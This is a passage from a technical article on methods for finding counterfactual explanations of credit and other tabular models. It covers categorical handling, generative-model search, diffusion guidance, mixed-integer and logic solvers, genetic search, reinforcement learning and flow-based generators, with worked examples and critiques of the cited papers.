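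Computing the true figure takes only three predictions, one for each housing level. Wang and Bui rule out this calculation for large networks with many levels, but a credit model is usually small. With several categorical features, the program can draw a category for each, then try every level of one feature at a time while holding the others at their drawn values. This gives an unbiased gradient. Fifteen features with four levels each need 60 rows per step, which a small network can score in one batch. For most tabular models, this is probably better than tuning a temperature.

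### Placing the levels on a scale

*Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, by Van Looveren and Klaise, replaces each one-hot block with a single number. The method measures the distance between every pair of levels, then places the levels on a line using *multidimensional scaling*, which turns a table of distances into positions. The search moves along this line, and the program maps the result to the nearest level before running the model.

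Seldon's *CFProto*, the documentation for this method in the Alibi software library, describes two ways to measure the distances between levels. The first uses the other features, so two levels are close if the people who have them are otherwise similar. The second uses the model's predictions, so two levels are close if the model gives them similar scores. The library can also combine the two.

Alibi's *Counterfactual explanations with one-hot encoded categorical variables* applies the method to census data, where a network with 57 input columns predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The search changes only 12 numbers, one for each original feature. Using the first kind of distance, the program ordered the education levels without being given an order: dropout, high school, associate degree, bachelor's, master's, professional school, doctorate. For a person with an associate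 degree, the counterfactual was a bachelor's degree, which raised the predicted probability of a high income from 0.29 to 0.62. The second kind of distance led to the same change.

Education suits this method because its levels have a natural order. Housing levels have no such order, so placing them on a line has the same problem as numbering them 1, 2 and 3. Van Looveren and Klaise also warn that the first distance can fail when a feature is unrelated to the others, and suggest using the second distance in that case.

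For a yes/no decision, the second distance sorts the levels by their average predicted score. Two levels are close if switching between them makes little difference to the decision. The distance doesn't measure how hard that switch would be for the applicant.

According to Seldon, the search will probably leave a feature unchanged if its levels are much further apart than those of other features. The library has a "smooth" setting that reduces such differences in spacing.

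The program maps each position to the nearest level, so the model's output is constant until the search crosses the midpoint between two levels. The prediction loss therefore has no slope along most of the line. The method's *prototype* term can supply a slope by pulling the candidate towards a prototype, which is a typical or nearby case from the desired class. Van Looveren and Klaise found that this pull can even replace the prediction loss. The program then needs the model only to check whether the class has changed.

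### Searching inside a generative model

The methods above treat each categorical feature separately, whereas an *autoencoder* handles the whole row at once. Its encoder network compresses a row into a short list of numbers, called the *latent code*, and its decoder network turns the code back into a row. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) adds noise to the code during training, so that nearby codes decode to similar rows.

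Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, use a VAE in a method called REVISE. The program encodes the applicant's row as z and runs gradient descent on z, with both the bank's model f and the decoder G held fixed. The loss is

loss(f(G(z)), approve) + λ × distance(x, G(z))

The search stops when the classifier assigns the desired class to the decoded row. Since the decoder was trained on real customer data, the rows it produces tend to resemble real ones. For example, if income and loan size rise together in the data, they will usually rise together in the counterfactual.

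A decoder doesn't guarantee a valid row. In a credit-card example from Joshi and colleagues, the customer had high spending in all of the last six months. REVISE changed this count from 6 to 0.0547 for a linear classifier and 1.9147 for a neural network. The neural-network result also gave a latest bill of 2,060 but a maximum bill over the last six months of 1,549, which is impossible because the maximum should include the latest bill. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this contradiction. Both results changed seven features and lowered the latest payment, which would be strange advice for someone trying to avoid default.

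TABCF, the method of Panagiotou and colleagues, fixes the categorical part of this problem. Its VAE uses a transformer, which treats each feature as a token and learns how the features depend on each other. For categorical features, the last layer of the decoder is a straight-through Gumbel-softmax with a temperature of 1. The bank's model therefore always receives valid one-hot blocks, while the gradient flows back to the latent code through smooth versions of them. Numerical features pass through a sigmoid, which keeps them within the range of the data but doesn't round them to whole numbers.

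The TABCF loss has three terms: the hinge loss, the L1 distance between the original and decoded rows, and the distance between the original and current latent codes. Panagiotou and colleagues tested different weights on census data and got the best overall balance with a weight of 1 for both distances.

TABCF's printed Gumbel formula takes the logarithm of the decoder's raw outputs, which can be negative, so an implementation should add the noise directly to the raw outputs instead. Because the noise is random, the same latent code can decode to "own" on one call and "rent" on the next. The implementation should therefore save the decoded row that produced the desired prediction rather than decode the latent code again later.

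### What the decoder adds and what it costs

A decoder with a discrete last layer always outputs valid categories. It also makes typical combinations of features more likely, but atypical ones can still occur, especially if the search moves far from the codes of real customers.

The first drawback is the amount of training. Panagiotou and colleagues train the VAE for 4,000 passes through the data before they can explain any decisions. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026) point out in *FlowCF* that both REVISE and TABCF then need a separate gradient descent for each explanation.

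The second drawback is reconstruction error. Even without any search, encoding and decoding a row doesn't return exactly the same row. An applicant who earns £30,000 might come back with £30,900, and the explanation would list a £900 raise that has nothing to do with the decision. For numbers, the program can correct this by decoding both the starting code and the final code, and adding only the difference between them to the original row. For a category, it can keep the original level unless the two decoded levels differ. It then has to run the model on the corrected row, because the correction can undo the approval.

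The third drawback is less control over which features change. One step in the latent code can alter age, marital status and income together. Panagiotou and colleagues leave the handling of features that must not change to future work. Joshi and colleagues suggest training the generative model to condition on such features. Resetting them to their original values after the search is easier, but it can produce an atypical row or one that the classifier rejects.

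Pawelczyk and colleagues add that searches in latent space sometimes get stuck before they reach an approval. Their method instead splits the row, so that the search changes one chosen feature directly, such as income, and a generative model adjusts the others to fit. The applicant can then see which change she has to make and which ones the model predicts will follow.

### Guiding a diffusion model

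A *diffusion model* generates data by removing noise in many small steps. Training adds more and more noise to real rows, and a network learns to reverse each step. For a numerical feature, the noise is a random shift. For a categorical feature, each step has some chance of replacing the category with a random one, until all categories are equally likely.

To get a counterfactual, the program adds noise to the applicant's row and then removes it while steering the result towards approval, which is called *classifier guidance*. If an unguided step would draw an income (in thousands of pounds) from a normal distribution with a mean of 31 and a variance of 4, and the log-probability of approval rises by 0.1 with each extra £1,000, guidance raises the mean by 4 × 0.1, to 31.4.

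A category has no mean that can shift in this way. The program would have to multiply each category's probability by the model's probability of approval for that category. Zhang and colleagues explain that with several categorical features, it would need a prediction for every combination of categories at every step. Their method, Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations (TDCE), avoids this by replacing each one-hot block with a Gumbel-softmax vector, so that one gradient covers all the categories.

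The guided step then has a simple form. If π is the vector of probabilities from the unguided step and g is the gradient of the log-probability of approval, the new scores are

log π + λ × g

The step multiplies each level's probability by exp(λ × g_i) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the tenant's block is at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the unguided step would give the same probabilities. Her logit is −0.25, and g is 1.41 for "own" and 0 for the other levels. With λ = 1, the step multiplies the probability of owning by 4.1, and rescaling gives (0.31, 0.64, 0.05).

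For numeric features, the guidance has one term that moves the values towards approval and another that pulls them back towards the applicant's original values. For categorical features, the formula has only the approval term, so only the starting point favours the original category. The printed algorithm also omits the pull-back term for numeric features, but the equation in the text includes it, and code should follow the equation.

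To freeze a feature, TDCE replaces it at each step with a noisy copy of its original value, and restores the exact value at the end. This lets the other features adjust to the frozen value during the search.

### The temperature bound

The formula for the guided step relies on an approximation to the Gumbel-softmax distribution. Zhang and colleagues bound the error, measured as a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero when two distributions are identical. They conclude that the approximation improves as the temperature falls.

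The paper gives two versions of the upper limit. With three levels, a temperature of 1 and a smallest entry of 0.01, the version in the main text gives −1.4, which is impossible. The appendix version gives 26.2, or 14.1 if the temperature is 0.3. The lower limits in this example are negative, so they add no information.

The conclusion also fails in a simple case with two equally likely levels. At a temperature of 1, the Gumbel-softmax distribution and the approximation are both uniform, so the divergence is exactly 0. At 0.1, the approximation is still uniform, but the Gumbel-softmax has almost all its probability near the two ends, and the divergence is about 9.6. The approximate formula does weight the legal categories in the right proportions, so the guided step is reasonable when the blocks are nearly one-hot, but the bound does not help in choosing a temperature.

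Zhang and colleagues chose the temperature by experiment, trying values from 0.1 to 5 for each dataset. On LendingClub loans, 0.3 gave the best match to the categories of approved loans. At lower temperatures, the gradient for the category vanished and the search relied mostly on the numerical features.

### Results for tabular diffusion

Zhang and colleagues compared TDCE with six other methods on four datasets. The table shows TDCE's results next to those of the 2017 method. Distance is the average squared change in the standardised numerical features.

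| Dataset | Categorical features | Validity, 2017 method | Validity, TDCE | Distance, 2017 method | Distance, TDCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | 1 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 1 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Census income | 2 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Law school | 3 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.81 |

With one feature frozen, TDCE's validity stayed at 0.98 or more on the LendingClub and law-school data but fell to 0.94 on Give Me Some Credit and 0.86 on census income. Once the diffusion model is trained, TDCE generates 100 counterfactuals in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, compared with about one second for the 2017 method.

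The validity figures for the 2017 method look too low. Panagiotou and colleagues ran the same library's version of it on census income data and got 0.99, compared with 0.57 here. They explained a different network, but such a large gap suggests the settings matter a lot, so TDCE's lead is probably smaller than it appears.

The datasets also hardly test the problem TDCE is meant to solve, since none has more than three categorical features. The LendingClub data has only one, the length of the loan, which is either 36 or 60 months, so running ordinary gradient descent once for each length would be enough.

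On that dataset, the credit score dominates the decision and the length of the loan matters little. The other methods mostly left the length unchanged, while TDCE changed it so that the counterfactuals had the same mix of lengths as the approved loans. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage of TDCE. It makes the set of counterfactuals look more like real approved loans, but a method that leaves an unimportant feature alone is better for an applicant who wants the smallest change.

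Zhang and colleagues call TDCE model-agnostic because it doesn't require training the classifier in any special way. But it needs the classifier's gradients, so it is model-specific in the sense used here.

### Edges in a graph

Some models take a network of connections as input. For example, a bank's fraud model might use records of which accounts have sent money to each other. A *graph neural network* makes a prediction for each account from that account's features and those of its neighbours. The connections, or *edges*, are yes/no features stored in an *adjacency matrix* A, which has a 1 for each connected pair and a 0 for every other pair.

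Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, look for the smallest set of edges whose removal changes a prediction. As *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) describes it, the method multiplies the adjacency matrix, entry by entry, by a mask M:

Â = M ⊙ A

The network's weights stay fixed, and descent changes only the mask. Each mask entry is an unconstrained number that a sigmoid maps to a value between 0 and 1. Thresholding that value at 0.5 determines whether the edge stays. The network makes its prediction from the thresholded mask, while the gradient comes from the smooth one, much as in the straight-through method. Each edge needs only one number, so there is no sum-to-one constraint to enforce.

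On three standard datasets, Lucic and colleagues found counterfactuals for most cases by removing fewer than three edges on average. At least 94% of the removed edges mattered for the original prediction. They could check this because the crucial edges in these datasets are known in advance, as *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) notes.

The mask can only delete edges, because multiplying a 0 in the adjacency matrix by anything still gives 0. It could show that an account would not have looked suspicious without a certain transfer, but not that a link to a well-established account would have cleared it. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) covers newer methods that can also add edges. This makes the search much larger, since a graph with 1,000 accounts and 3,000 edges has 3,000 possible deletions but 496,500 possible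 additions. Limiting the candidates to plausible connections helps.

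## Exact solvers for constraints that must hold

If every repair still ends in a refusal, the bank can't tell whether the applicant has no counterfactual, as in the min(rent, own) model, or the search missed one. Even if the search finds a counterfactual, a closer one may exist. The bank can't settle either question with gradient descent, because the method evaluates the model only at the points it passes through.

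An exact solver can answer both, because it rules out whole regions of inputs at once. According to *CONFEX* (2025), such a solver returns a valid and optimal counterfactual if one exists, whereas gradient methods may miss it or return a more distant one. But the solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### Writing the network as a mixed-integer program

In a *mixed-integer program*, a solver minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, and some of the variables must be whole numbers. Most of a neural network already fits this form because each layer computes weighted sums, but the function applied between layers does not. The most common such function is the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

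Suppose z always lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. One binary variable s, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and four inequalities then describe the output h exactly:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u × s

h ≤ z − l × (1 − s)

For example, suppose a unit has z = income − 2 × loans, where income ranges from 2 to 8 (in tens of thousands of pounds) and the number of loans from 0 to 3. Then z lies between −4 and 8, and the last two inequalities become h ≤ 8s and h ≤ z + 4(1 − s).

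| Applicant | z | If s = 0 | If s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 3, two loans | −1 | h = 0 | impossible (h ≥ 0 and h ≤ −1) |
| Income 5, one loan | 3 | impossible (h ≥ 3 and h ≤ 0) | h = 3 |

In both rows, the inequalities allow only the correct value of h. This is called the *big-M* encoding, where "M" stands for constants like the 8 and the 4, which are large enough to keep an inequality from restricting h when it shouldn't apply.

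The final sigmoid isn't linear, but the program can leave it out and require a logit of at least 0 instead of a score of at least 0.5. The rules for the features are also linear:

| Rule | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Exactly one housing category | rent, own and free are each 0 or 1, and rent + own + free = 1 |
| Whole number of loans | loans is an integer from 0 to 3 |
| Age can't fall | new age ≥ current age |
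| Feature can't change | new value = original value |
| Three ordered education levels | e₁ ≥ e₂ ≥ e₃, each 0 or 1, so the second level is (1, 1, 0) |
| At most two features change | size of each change ≤ feature's range × c, each c is 0 or 1, and the c's add up to at most 2 |

*Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2024) uses the last rule to limit the number of changes directly, which a gradient-based loss can't do. These rules have no weights to tune, and the solution needs no rounding.

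The solver can prove that no counterfactual exists for the min(rent, own) model. The model's logit is −1 + 4 × (own − h), with h = max(0, own − rent), so approval requires own − h to be at least 0.25. For anyone who rents or lives for free, own is 0 and h is at least 0. For an owner, own is 1 and h is at least 1. In every case own − h is at most 0, so the solver reports that the program has no solution.

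### How the solver proves that nothing is closer

Solvers for these programs use *branch and bound*. Suppose again that the tenant's logit is −1, owning adds 2.5, each extra £10,000 of income adds 0.8, and a switch of housing adds 2 to the distance. The solver could proceed like this:

1. It lets the housing entries be fractions. The closest approval moves 0.4 from rent to own, at a distance of 0.8. Every legal row is also allowed in this easier problem, so no legal answer can be closer than 0.8.
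2. It fixes "own" at 0. The closest approval is now a raise of £12,500, at a distance of 1.25.
3. It fixes "own" at 1. The distance is at least 2, so the solver discards this branch.

No branches remain, which proves that the raise is the nearest counterfactual. Descent on the relaxed problem would have stopped after the first step.

In a network, the solver also has to branch on whether each ReLU is on or off. Twenty ReLUs have up to 1,048,576 combinations, although a good solver rules out most of them without checking each one.

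How many branches the solver can discard depends on the bounds l and u. While s is still a fraction, the inequalities allow outputs that the real unit can't produce. At z = −1 the correct output is 0, but the relaxed unit can output up to 2 with bounds of −4 and 8, and up to 26 with loose bounds of −40 and 80. Loose bounds make approval look much easier in the relaxed problem than it is, so the solver has to split many more branches before it can rule them out.

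### MACE: narrowing the distance by bisection

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) uses a logic solver instead. Its method, MACE, translates the trained model into a logical formula. For example, a ReLU with input z and output h becomes "either h = z and z ≥ 0, or h = 0 and z < 0". Further formulas require that the feature values be legal and that the distance from the applicant, on a scale from 0 to 1, be at most δ. The solver either finds a row that satisfies all the formulas or proves that there is none.

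Each run gives a yes or a no for one value of δ, so MACE halves the remaining interval each time. If the nearest counterfactual is at a distance of 0.30, the search begins as follows:

| δ | Result | The nearest distance is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | found | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | none exists | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | found | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | found | 0.25 and 0.3125 |

Ten runs narrow the interval to less than 0.001, and 17 runs to less than 0.00001. The lower end is a distance within which provably no counterfactual exists. The algorithm as printed never tries δ = 1, so when an applicant has no counterfactual, it proves this only for distances up to just below 1. Trying δ = 1 first fixes this.

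"Model-agnostic" in the title means the method can handle trees, forests, logistic regression and neural networks. But the method needs the complete model, so it is model-specific in the sense used here.

Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on a neural network with two hidden layers of 10 units each, using 500 people each from census income, credit-card and COMPAS data. MACE found a counterfactual for everyone. With a precision of 0.001 and an L1 distance, the census counterfactuals were on average 92% closer than the nearest real person with the desired decision. The average was 85% on the credit data but only 3% on COMPAS, probably because COMPAS has so few possible rows that a real person often already matches the best counterfactual.

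The average time per person was 3 minutes on COMPAS, 55 minutes on the credit data and 9.5 hours on the census data, for a network with only 20 hidden units.

### Fewer undecided units

In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) save time by determining as many ReLU states as possible before the solver starts. In the example unit, z ranges from −4 to 8 across all possible applicants. But if the search covers only people with two loans and incomes from £25,000 to £35,000, z lies between −1.5 and −0.5. The unit is off for all of them, so its output is 0 and it needs no binary variable. Each unit settled this way halves the number of possible on/off combinations.

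The search therefore starts with a very small distance, where most units are decided, and doubles it until it finds a counterfactual. It then bisects the last interval.

The bounds must be tight for this to work. The simplest method adds up the worst cases from the previous layer, but it ignores how units depend on each other. Mohammadi and colleagues give an example with two inputs between −1 and 2. One unit computes x₁ + x₂, another computes −x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds the two (without ReLUs, for simplicity). The result is always 0, but the simple method gives a range from −6 to 6. Mohammadi and colleagues instead solve two small optimisation problems for each unit, one for its lowest value and one for its highest, subject to the constraints from earlier layers.

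They built three versions:

- **MIP-SAT** removes the decided ReLUs from MACE's formula and then runs the logic solver.
- **MIP-EXP** uses a mixed-integer solver to push the logit towards approval within the current distance, and stops as soon as the decision changes.
- **MIP-OBJ** skips the doubling and minimises the distance directly.

On the same three datasets and network size, MIP-OBJ matched MACE's distances and ran much faster. It also found closer counterfactuals than DiCE did, in less time. DiCE found none for 2 of the 500 people in the census data. It ran with its default settings, except that diversity was off, so tuning might have reduced its distances.

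Mohammadi and colleagues then made the networks deeper and tested 50 people for each size. The table shows the average share of people for whom each method found a valid counterfactual.

| Dataset | MIP-OBJ | MIP-EXP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 99.1% | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Credit | 100% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Census income | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |

In theory, the exact methods never miss a case. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the misses that occur in practice to numerical instability in the solver. Solvers usually accept a binary variable as 0 if it is within about 0.00001 of 0. With an upper bound of 8, a unit that should be off could output 0.00008, which hardly matters. If a programmer sets the bounds to plus and minus 1,000,000 to be safe, the same unit could output 10. Tight bounds reduce this risk, and running the original network on the returned row catches false approvals.

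On the larger datasets, the exact methods slowed down more than DiCE as the networks grew, though their counterfactuals remained much closer.

### Linear models and linear regions

A linear model has no ReLUs, so the only binary variables come from the features. Russell uses this in his integer program for the FICO credit data, where some columns mix numbers with special codes. He gives each of these columns an indicator for each code and one for "has a number", and requires them to add up to 1. The number can change only if its indicator is on. He estimates that the 2017 method would need about 4 million runs to cover every combination of codes.

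For one applicant, the program found that the rating would have been good if the external risk estimate had been 72 instead of −9, so the application's only problem was a missing credit bureau record.

To get alternative explanations, Russell forbids a change that an earlier one used and solves the program again. If a new ban leaves no solution, he lifts it. He tried this on the law-school data with a logistic regression instead of a neural network. For each of the two white students with above-average predictions, it produced an explanation in which changing only their race lowered the prediction to below average. In the 2017 article's L1 results, only the black students' counterfactuals had revealed a racial bias.

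The final version of Russell's program, as printed, applies the model's weights to the size of each numerical change. It should apply them to the new values, so code should not copy the printed version exactly.

*Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) covers similar programs for tree ensembles, which have no useful gradient.

A ReLU network is also linear within each region of inputs where none of its units switches on or off. In *PICE*, Villani, Albini and colleagues (2024) list all of these regions, cut them along the decision boundary, and find the nearest point in any approved region. They prove that this point is the nearest counterfactual in Euclidean distance.

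For networks with three layers of seven units, PICE took about 64 seconds per person on census data. Listing every region is the bottleneck, because n units can create up to 2ⁿ of them. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) says that listing them all is generally infeasible even for small networks. A faster version of PICE examines only the regions that contain randomly sampled points near the person. It took 0.7 seconds but no longer guarantees the nearest counterfactual.

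The proof also treats categories as continuous, and PICE rounds them afterwards. Before rounding, its average distance on the census data was 0.06, compared with 0.69 for the 2017 method. After rounding, with a distance that counts changed categories, PICE averaged 6.76 and the 2017 method 7.01. Almost all of the advantage disappeared, so PICE is a poor choice for data with many categories. A mixed-integer program keeps its guarantee on such data because its solutions cannot contain fractional categories.

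### The network sizes that solvers can handle

Tsiourvas and colleagues tried the direct mixed-integer program on six-layer networks with a limit of 60 seconds per person. With 100 or 200 units per layer, it returned nothing. With 50 units per layer, it returned counterfactuals that were worse than those of much simpler methods, as these averages for 20 people in the census data show:

| Method | Distance | Seconds |
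|---|---|---|
| Direct mixed-integer program | 1.90 | 60 |
| DiCE | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| Nearest real person with the desired decision | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Five regions near the applicant | 0.36 | 0.66 |

The last row is their own method. It considers only linear regions that contain a person from the data with the desired decision, and solves a small problem in each of the five closest. Each ReLU is fixed as on or off within a region, so the method remains practical for larger networks. It took 15 seconds at 200 units per layer. It can miss a closer counterfactual in a region that contains no such person.

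The most recent results are for small networks. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) tested networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units on 21 datasets. The solver finished all 3,755 cases on a laptop, taking 0.31 seconds per case on average and 28 seconds at most. DiCE took 0.41 seconds on average.

Ignatiev and colleagues solve an easier problem than MACE does, so these times are not directly comparable with MACE's. Their program starts with every feature free to change and goes through them one at a time. If the solver can still find a row with a different decision when a feature keeps its original value, the program freezes that feature. At the end, every remaining change is necessary, but the result need not be the nearest counterfactual or have the fewest changes. For example, it could require an applicant to change both her housing and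 her number of loans because neither change is enough alone, even though a raise would have been enough. DiCE changed fewer features in about a fifth of the cases.

Solvers can therefore handle a few dozen ReLUs easily, but a few hundred can be too many for a one-minute limit. Between these sizes, the solving time depends on the bounds, the number of features and the distance, so it is best to time the solver on a sample of real cases.

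Faster solvers will help, but large networks pose a theoretical obstacle. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) shows that even finding a counterfactual whose L1 distance is close to the minimum is hard in the worst case. For a ReLU network with n neurons, any polynomial-time algorithm can return a counterfactual roughly ln n times as far from the input as the nearest one, which is about 7 times as far with 1,000 neurons. Typical cases may be much easier.

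### Combining a solver with gradient search

Running gradient descent first can leave the solver a smaller problem. Suppose descent, rounding and repair have produced a counterfactual that the model approves and that satisfies every constraint, at a distance of 1.3. The nearest counterfactual can't be further away than that, so the solver only needs to search within 1.3. This tightens the bounds on the ReLUs' inputs, so more ReLUs are known to be on or off before the search starts. Most solvers also accept the gradient result as a starting solution. Gradient descent and the solver have to measure distance the same way, including the amount that a category switch adds.

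The solver may find a closer counterfactual or prove that there is none. If it runs out of time, it can still report a lower bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual. If the bound is 1.1, for example, the bank knows that its counterfactual is at most 18% further away than the nearest one.

If the network is too large even for this, the program can fix every ReLU in its state at the rounded, approved row. The network is then linear, and a small integer program finds the best legal row in that region. This row is often better than the one from gradient descent, but the method does not rule out a better row in another region.

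A full solver run is worth the time for small models, audits and disputed cases. In an audit, it can measure how much more people would have to change under a restriction. Karimi and colleagues did this with MACE for a random forest trained on census data. Under the L1 distance, the nearest counterfactual changed the person's age in 20% of cases. Holding age fixed for these people doubled the average distance. Because MACE finds nearly optimal distances with and without the restriction, the increase reflects the model's reliance on age, not a weakness of the search.

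An applicant might argue that no change to her finances would have got her the loan. The bank can check this by fixing every other feature and running the solver. If the program has no solution, she is right, at least within the ranges the bank allowed for income and debt.

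## Choosing between gradient-based and model-agnostic search

Gradient descent and exact solvers both need access to the model's internals. A model-agnostic method only generates complete rows and runs the model on them, so it also works for an outside auditor or for a bank whose model is a random forest. The rows can be legal from the start, so this kind of method is also worth considering for a neural network with many categorical features.

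### Random and growing-sphere sampling

The simplest method changes a few features at random and checks the decision. The DiCE library has a random mode alongside its gradient search. According to *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021), this mode gradually increases the number of features it samples. A sampler can draw valid categories and whole numbers directly, so nothing needs rounding.

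The drawback of sampling is that it can take many tries. If the model approves 1% of the rows that the sampler can draw, there is a 37% chance that a hundred draws will include no approved row. The first approved row is also unlikely to be the closest one.

Growing-sphere search keeps the result close by sampling points near the applicant first and widening the search only if the model approves none of them. This suits numbers, but a category can't be changed by a small amount. CCHVAE, the method in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019), therefore searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder. The program encodes the applicant's row, samples nearby codes, decodes each one and classifies the decoded row with the model. The decoder has a different type of output for each type of feature, such as a category or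 a count. CCHVAE measures distance between codes instead of rows, so nobody has to define a distance between categories such as renting and owning.

*Simple Steps to Success* (2023) reports that CCHVAE can fail when the changeable features depend strongly on the fixed ones. For example, if few 22-year-olds in the data have high incomes, the decoder will rarely generate a high income for a 22-year-old, even if the model would approve that applicant. MCCE, one of the methods compared in *CounterFlowNet* (2026), also relies on patterns in the data. It draws the changeable features from a conditional distribution instead of searching outwards from the applicant.

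### Genetic search

A genetic algorithm improves on random sampling by building on its best tries. It keeps a population of candidate rows and repeats four steps:

1. Mutate some rows by changing one or more features.
2. Combine pairs of rows, taking some features from each.
3. Run the model on the new rows and score them.
4. Keep the best rows for the next round.

A mutation in a genetic search changes a category directly. In the tenant's case, it replaces (1, 0, 0) with (0, 1, 0), and the model returns a logit of 1.5, an approval. Unlike gradient descent, the search never passes through values between the two categories, so it can't count a partial switch as an approval. It also works the same way whether owning adds 2.5 or 5 to the logit, whereas the relaxed search got stuck at 0.4 with the larger effect.

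Gradient descent works better than genetic search for numerical features because the gradient gives the direction for every feature at once, while mutations change values in random directions and by random amounts. Both methods struggle with categorical features that affect the score only in combination. Ten features with four levels each allow 30 single switches and 405 pairs of switches. If approval needs one particular pair and neither switch raises the score alone, the genetic search has to find that pair by chance.

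Selection also works much better with scores than with labels. If the system returns only "approve" or "refuse", a row just under the threshold gets the same label as one far below it. Starting from rows the model already approves and moving them towards the applicant then works better.

The scoring rule in step 3 can also cause failures. Samoilescu and colleagues tested DiCE's genetic mode with five types of model. On census income data, only 34% of its results were valid, compared with more than 99% for the random mode. They point out that the genetic mode adds a prediction term to a distance term, so a refused row close to the applicant can score better than an approved row further away. Ranking every approved row above every refused one would fix this.

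A multi-objective search avoids adding the terms together. For example, MOC, by Dandl and colleagues, returns solutions with different trade-offs between properties such as proximity and sparsity, according to *DiCoFlex* (Furman, Marszalek and colleagues, 2025). Duong and colleagues use the multi-objective algorithm NSGA-II, which favours *non-dominated* candidates. A candidate is non-dominated if no other is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

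The earlier applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £12,000 provides an example:

| Change | Features changed | Squared distance | Non-dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone | 1 | 0.64 | yes |
| Debt alone | 1 | 1.00 | no |
| Both | 2 | 0.39 | yes |

Changing debt alone is eliminated because changing income alone is closer and changes no more features. The applicant can choose between the other two options. There is no λ to tune. Duong and colleagues warn that gradient-free searches are inefficient when the space is large. They guide their own search with a typical case from the desired class, and add an objective that preserves causal relationships between features.

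### Reinforcement learning

All of the methods above search again for every applicant. Samoilescu and colleagues instead train a network, the *actor*, to produce counterfactuals. In each training round:

1. An encoder compresses the applicant's row into a code.
2. The actor receives the code, the current and desired classes, and any limits on the features. It outputs a new code.
3. A decoder turns the new code into a row. The program clips numbers to their permitted ranges, converts ages to whole numbers and picks one level for each category.
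4. The model classifies this legal row. The reward is 1 if the class is right and 0 if it isn't.
5. A second network, the *critic*, learns to predict the reward. The actor's weights then move in the direction that raises the critic's prediction.

Training still uses gradient descent, but the gradient of the reward comes from the critic instead of the bank's model. That model can therefore be a random forest, and step 3 can contain rounding or any other non-differentiable code. The actor also learns to keep changes small and rows realistic.

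During training, the program sets random limits on the features, so a user can later choose new limits without retraining. For example, a user could allow age to rise by at most five years and restrict education to a bachelor's or master's degree.

Across five datasets, average validity ranged from 87% to 99%. On breast-cancer data with only categorical features, removing the autoencoder lowered validity from 99% to 91%. Samoilescu and colleagues explain that their training algorithm works in a continuous space, which the autoencoder provides. These results are from 2021, and newer generators don't need a critic.

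### Generators that answer in one pass

DiCoFlex trains a *normalising flow*, a network that turns random noise into realistic rows through reversible steps. For each training row, the program finds the most similar rows that the model assigns to the other class, and the flow learns to produce rows like them. The trained flow can then generate several counterfactuals for a new applicant in a single pass.

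The user can ask for fewer changes by lowering an exponent p in the distance measure:

distance = (Σ |x_k − x′_k|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is the ordinary Euclidean distance. With p = 0.01, each changed feature adds about 1 to the sum, whatever the size of the change. One change of 3 units gives a sum of 1.01, and two changes of 0.1 give 1.95, so the row with a single large change counts as closer. The flow is trained with different values of p, so the user can choose p for each explanation.

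Freezing features works less well because DiCoFlex only discourages changes to them. In a test on census data, it still changed race in 5.2% of cases and sex in 4.5% when these features were supposed to stay fixed. A program that uses DiCoFlex should discard any rows in which a frozen feature changed.

A flow works with continuous values, so categorical features must be converted first. In the CEL library, Furman and colleagues map categories to continuous values before training flows, and reversing the mapping restores valid categories.

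FlowCF, by Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, makes it possible to leave features exactly unchanged. The training has three steps:

1. A network learns to move each refused row towards its ten nearest approved rows. It outputs a shift for each number and a set of probabilities for each category.
2. A second network learns a *gate* g for each feature, which closes if the approval doesn't need that feature to change.
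3. The first network trains again with the gates fixed, to make the remaining changes smaller.

The counterfactual is

x′ = (1 − g) × x + g × F(x)

where F(x) is the first network's proposal. During training, g can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the final explanation, the program rounds each gate to 0 or 1 and takes the most probable level of each category whose gate is open. A closed gate leaves a feature at exactly its original value, so users can freeze age or race by closing its gate.

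FlowCF doesn't run the bank's model when it generates an explanation, so it can return a row that the bank would reject. The program should therefore run the model once on every result.

### Surrogates and generators trained through a model

A program with only black-box access to a model can still use gradients by training a *surrogate*, a differentiable network that imitates the black box's decisions, and running gradient descent through it. FlowCF uses a surrogate during training to check whether its proposals lead to approval, so it needs only the black box's labels.

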